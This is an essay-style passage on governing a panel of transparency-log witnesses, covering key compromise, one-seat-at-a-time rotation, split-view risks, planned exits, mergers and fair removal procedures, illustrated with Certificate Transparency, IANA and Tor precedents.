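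In May 2020 an attacker broke into a certificate log that DigiCert ran. DigiCert could not tell whether the attacker had taken the log's signing key, so it assumed the key was compromised, according to *CT2 Log Compromised via Salt Vulnerability* (2020). Chrome then retired the log. O'Brien (2020), writing for Chrome in *Upcoming Retirement of DigiCert Log Server 2*, explained that Chrome cannot tell an accident from deliberate misbehaviour and therefore treats almost every incident as deliberate. Overseers of a witness panel cannot tell the two apart either, so they should remove a key on suspicion. Removing a key does little harm, because six witnesses are enough to keep the log running.

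Rejecting every signature the log had already made would have broken millions of certificates, so Chrome kept accepting those from before a cut-off date, as long as the certificate also had a signature from a log still in good standing. A participant in the thread noticed that the cut-off came about a day after the break-in. O'Brien answered that an earlier date would have broken certificates without making users any safer, because every certificate still needed the other signature.

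A key-release machine can stop accepting a stolen key at once, because it relies only on the newest checkpoint, which covers every earlier entry. Investigators who look at an old checkpoint need more care, because a thief can write any date into a forged cosignature. They should count a cosignature from a stolen key only if the witness's public list showed it before the theft and someone else kept a copy of that list.

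Old keys are still dangerous after an orderly departure. In *Retiring DigiCert Log Server (aka "CT1") in Chrome* (2022), a participant described how an attacker could use two departing logs to meet browsers' requirement for signatures from two logs. The attacker could forge one signature with the stolen key of a log that Chrome had already retired, and get the other from a second log shortly before it closed, when no monitor would have time to read the new entry.

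If a key-release machine kept accepting the keys of former witnesses, two stolen keys would be enough for a split view, even if all seven current witnesses were honest. The thief could sign both versions of the log with the two old keys, then send one version to three current witnesses and the other to three different ones. The machine should therefore accept only the current panel's keys. A departing witness should destroy its key in front of an inspector, but keep its server running until the overseers have compared checkpoints one last time.

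Deleting a former witness from every list can also make genuine older records fail verification. *Handle historical Sigsum policies*, by the user mchack-work, describes a customer who buys a security device whose record carries a signature from a witness that has since closed. The checking software no longer lists that witness, so it rejects the record. Sigsum gives its built-in policies dated names, such as "sigsum-generic-2025-1" in Rudberg's description. Overseers can date their panel lists the same way, so that an insurer examining a 2027 checkpoint in 2031 can look up who was on the panel in 2027, while the key-release machine uses only the latest list.

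### One seat at a time

IANA replaces at most one officer for length of service at each scheduled ceremony, to limit disruption and pass on knowledge. Officers become eligible for mandatory retirement after five years, though one has served since 2010. A witness panel has another reason to change gradually, since verifiers may not all switch to a new list at the same moment.

If the overseers replace three of seven witnesses, the key-release machine may have the new list while the insurer still uses the old one. Four witnesses are on both lists. The developer could send one version of the log to the three departing witnesses and two of those four, giving the insurer the five signatures it needs. It could send a contradictory version to the three newcomers and the other two, giving the machine its five. This would work even if every witness acted honestly. If the overseers replaced only two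 witnesses at once, the developer would need one bad witness to do the same, and if they replaced one, it would need two.

Overseers should change one seat at a time and wait until every verifier confirms that it has the new list before changing another. If each witness serves for five years, a seven-seat panel needs a new witness every eight or nine months.

They should also remove the old key before adding the new one. If the machine briefly accepted eight keys with a quorum of five, two bad witnesses could create a split view. With six keys, a split view would take four bad witnesses, although two refusals could block the log. For a gap of a few hours, risking a delay is better than risking a split view.

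A successor can prepare while its predecessor is still signing. Clements says keys from Chrome's test phase will not be valid in production, so operators have to generate new ones. A candidate for an access log could similarly spend three months cosigning with a trial key that no verifier counts. In an older policy file, the Tor Project asked prospective directory authorities for three months of stable service and an intention to continue for at least another year. During the trial, overseers can run the altered-proof test and see how the candidate handles a contradictory checkpoint from a test log.

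### Outages, departures and mergers

Spare witnesses make all these changes easier. IANA calls more than three officers to each ceremony in case some have travel problems, according to its *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives*. A panel of seven could have two spares that receive and store every checkpoint but whose signatures do not count. A spare that takes over a seat already has the log's history, so it does not have to accept its first checkpoint on trust.

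A witness that returns after a long outage should not count again until someone has tested it. In March 2025 two DigiCert logs had trouble for more than a week. *Retiring DigiCert Wyvern2025h1 and Sphinx2025h1 in Chrome* (DeBlasio, 2025) reports that after their error rates returned to normal, Chrome kept finding certificates missing from the logs despite promises to include them. Chrome retired both logs. A witness's server may likewise respond normally after its operator has restored an old backup, so overseers should compare its stored checkpoint with the last one it published.

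Let's Encrypt set a good example of a planned exit when it closed its older certificate logs. In *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, Aas (2025) announced in August that the logs would stop taking new entries at the end of November and shut down three months later. Let's Encrypt had already postponed those dates once so that browsers would fully trust the replacements first. A witness leaving for ordinary reasons should give a similar six months' notice. It keeps the right to resign without notice in cases such as a secret order, and a sudden resignation is more informative when ordinary ones are announced in advance.

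Mergers can unintentionally break the limits. If a London company bought the Swiss security firm, the American and British governments could together direct three seats instead of two, which is enough for a split view. The firm should report the deal when it is signed, because waiting until the sale closes would leave the panel exposed while the overseers looked for a successor. If confidentiality rules prevent this, the firm should report the deal no later than the day it is publicly announced.

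### Removing a witness without purging a critic

Overseers need to be able to remove a witness that has done nothing wrong. In 2021 a single bit changed in the stored data of DigiCert's Yeti2022 log, possibly because of a hardware fault or a cosmic ray. DigiCert could not repair the entry, so Chrome retired the log while stressing that there was no evidence DigiCert was at fault, according to *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome* (2021). A similar error in a witness's stored root hash would make it reject every later checkpoint, and its operator might accuse the developer of rewriting the log. The overseers could clear this up quickly, because the developer's signature would no longer match the damaged checkpoint.

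A developer could also abuse a no-fault removal power to get rid of a critic. It could complain about slow replies, propose a friendlier successor and repeat this until it had the three seats it needed for a split view. Limiting ordinary replacements to one every three months would make this take at least six months. The overseers should choose the spares in advance, so that the developer can't use an emergency to rush in a friendly witness.

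Tor Project's *Agree and Prepare Formal Procedure to Add/Remove DirAuths* requests formal rules for adding and removing directory authorities. It suggests, as an example, a three-day vote by signed email in which seven votes are enough to decide and too few votes mean no change. An authority facing removal would not vote on its own case. For an access log, neither the accused witness nor the developer should have a vote. The developer should be able to bring a complaint if it puts its evidence in writing, and the witness should have two weeks to reply before the overseers decide.

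No removal should take effect while the witness has an unresolved alarm against the developer. This rule should cover only alarms backed by two conflicting checkpoints with the developer's signature, because otherwise a bad witness could raise an alarm just to block its own removal. If a witness's key may have been stolen, the overseers have to remove the key immediately, even during an unresolved alarm, but they can let the organisation keep its seat with a new key.

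A removed witness should also keep receiving checkpoints for a year, though its signature would no longer count. The developer would then gain little by forcing out a witness shortly before rewriting the log, because that witness would still receive the evidence.
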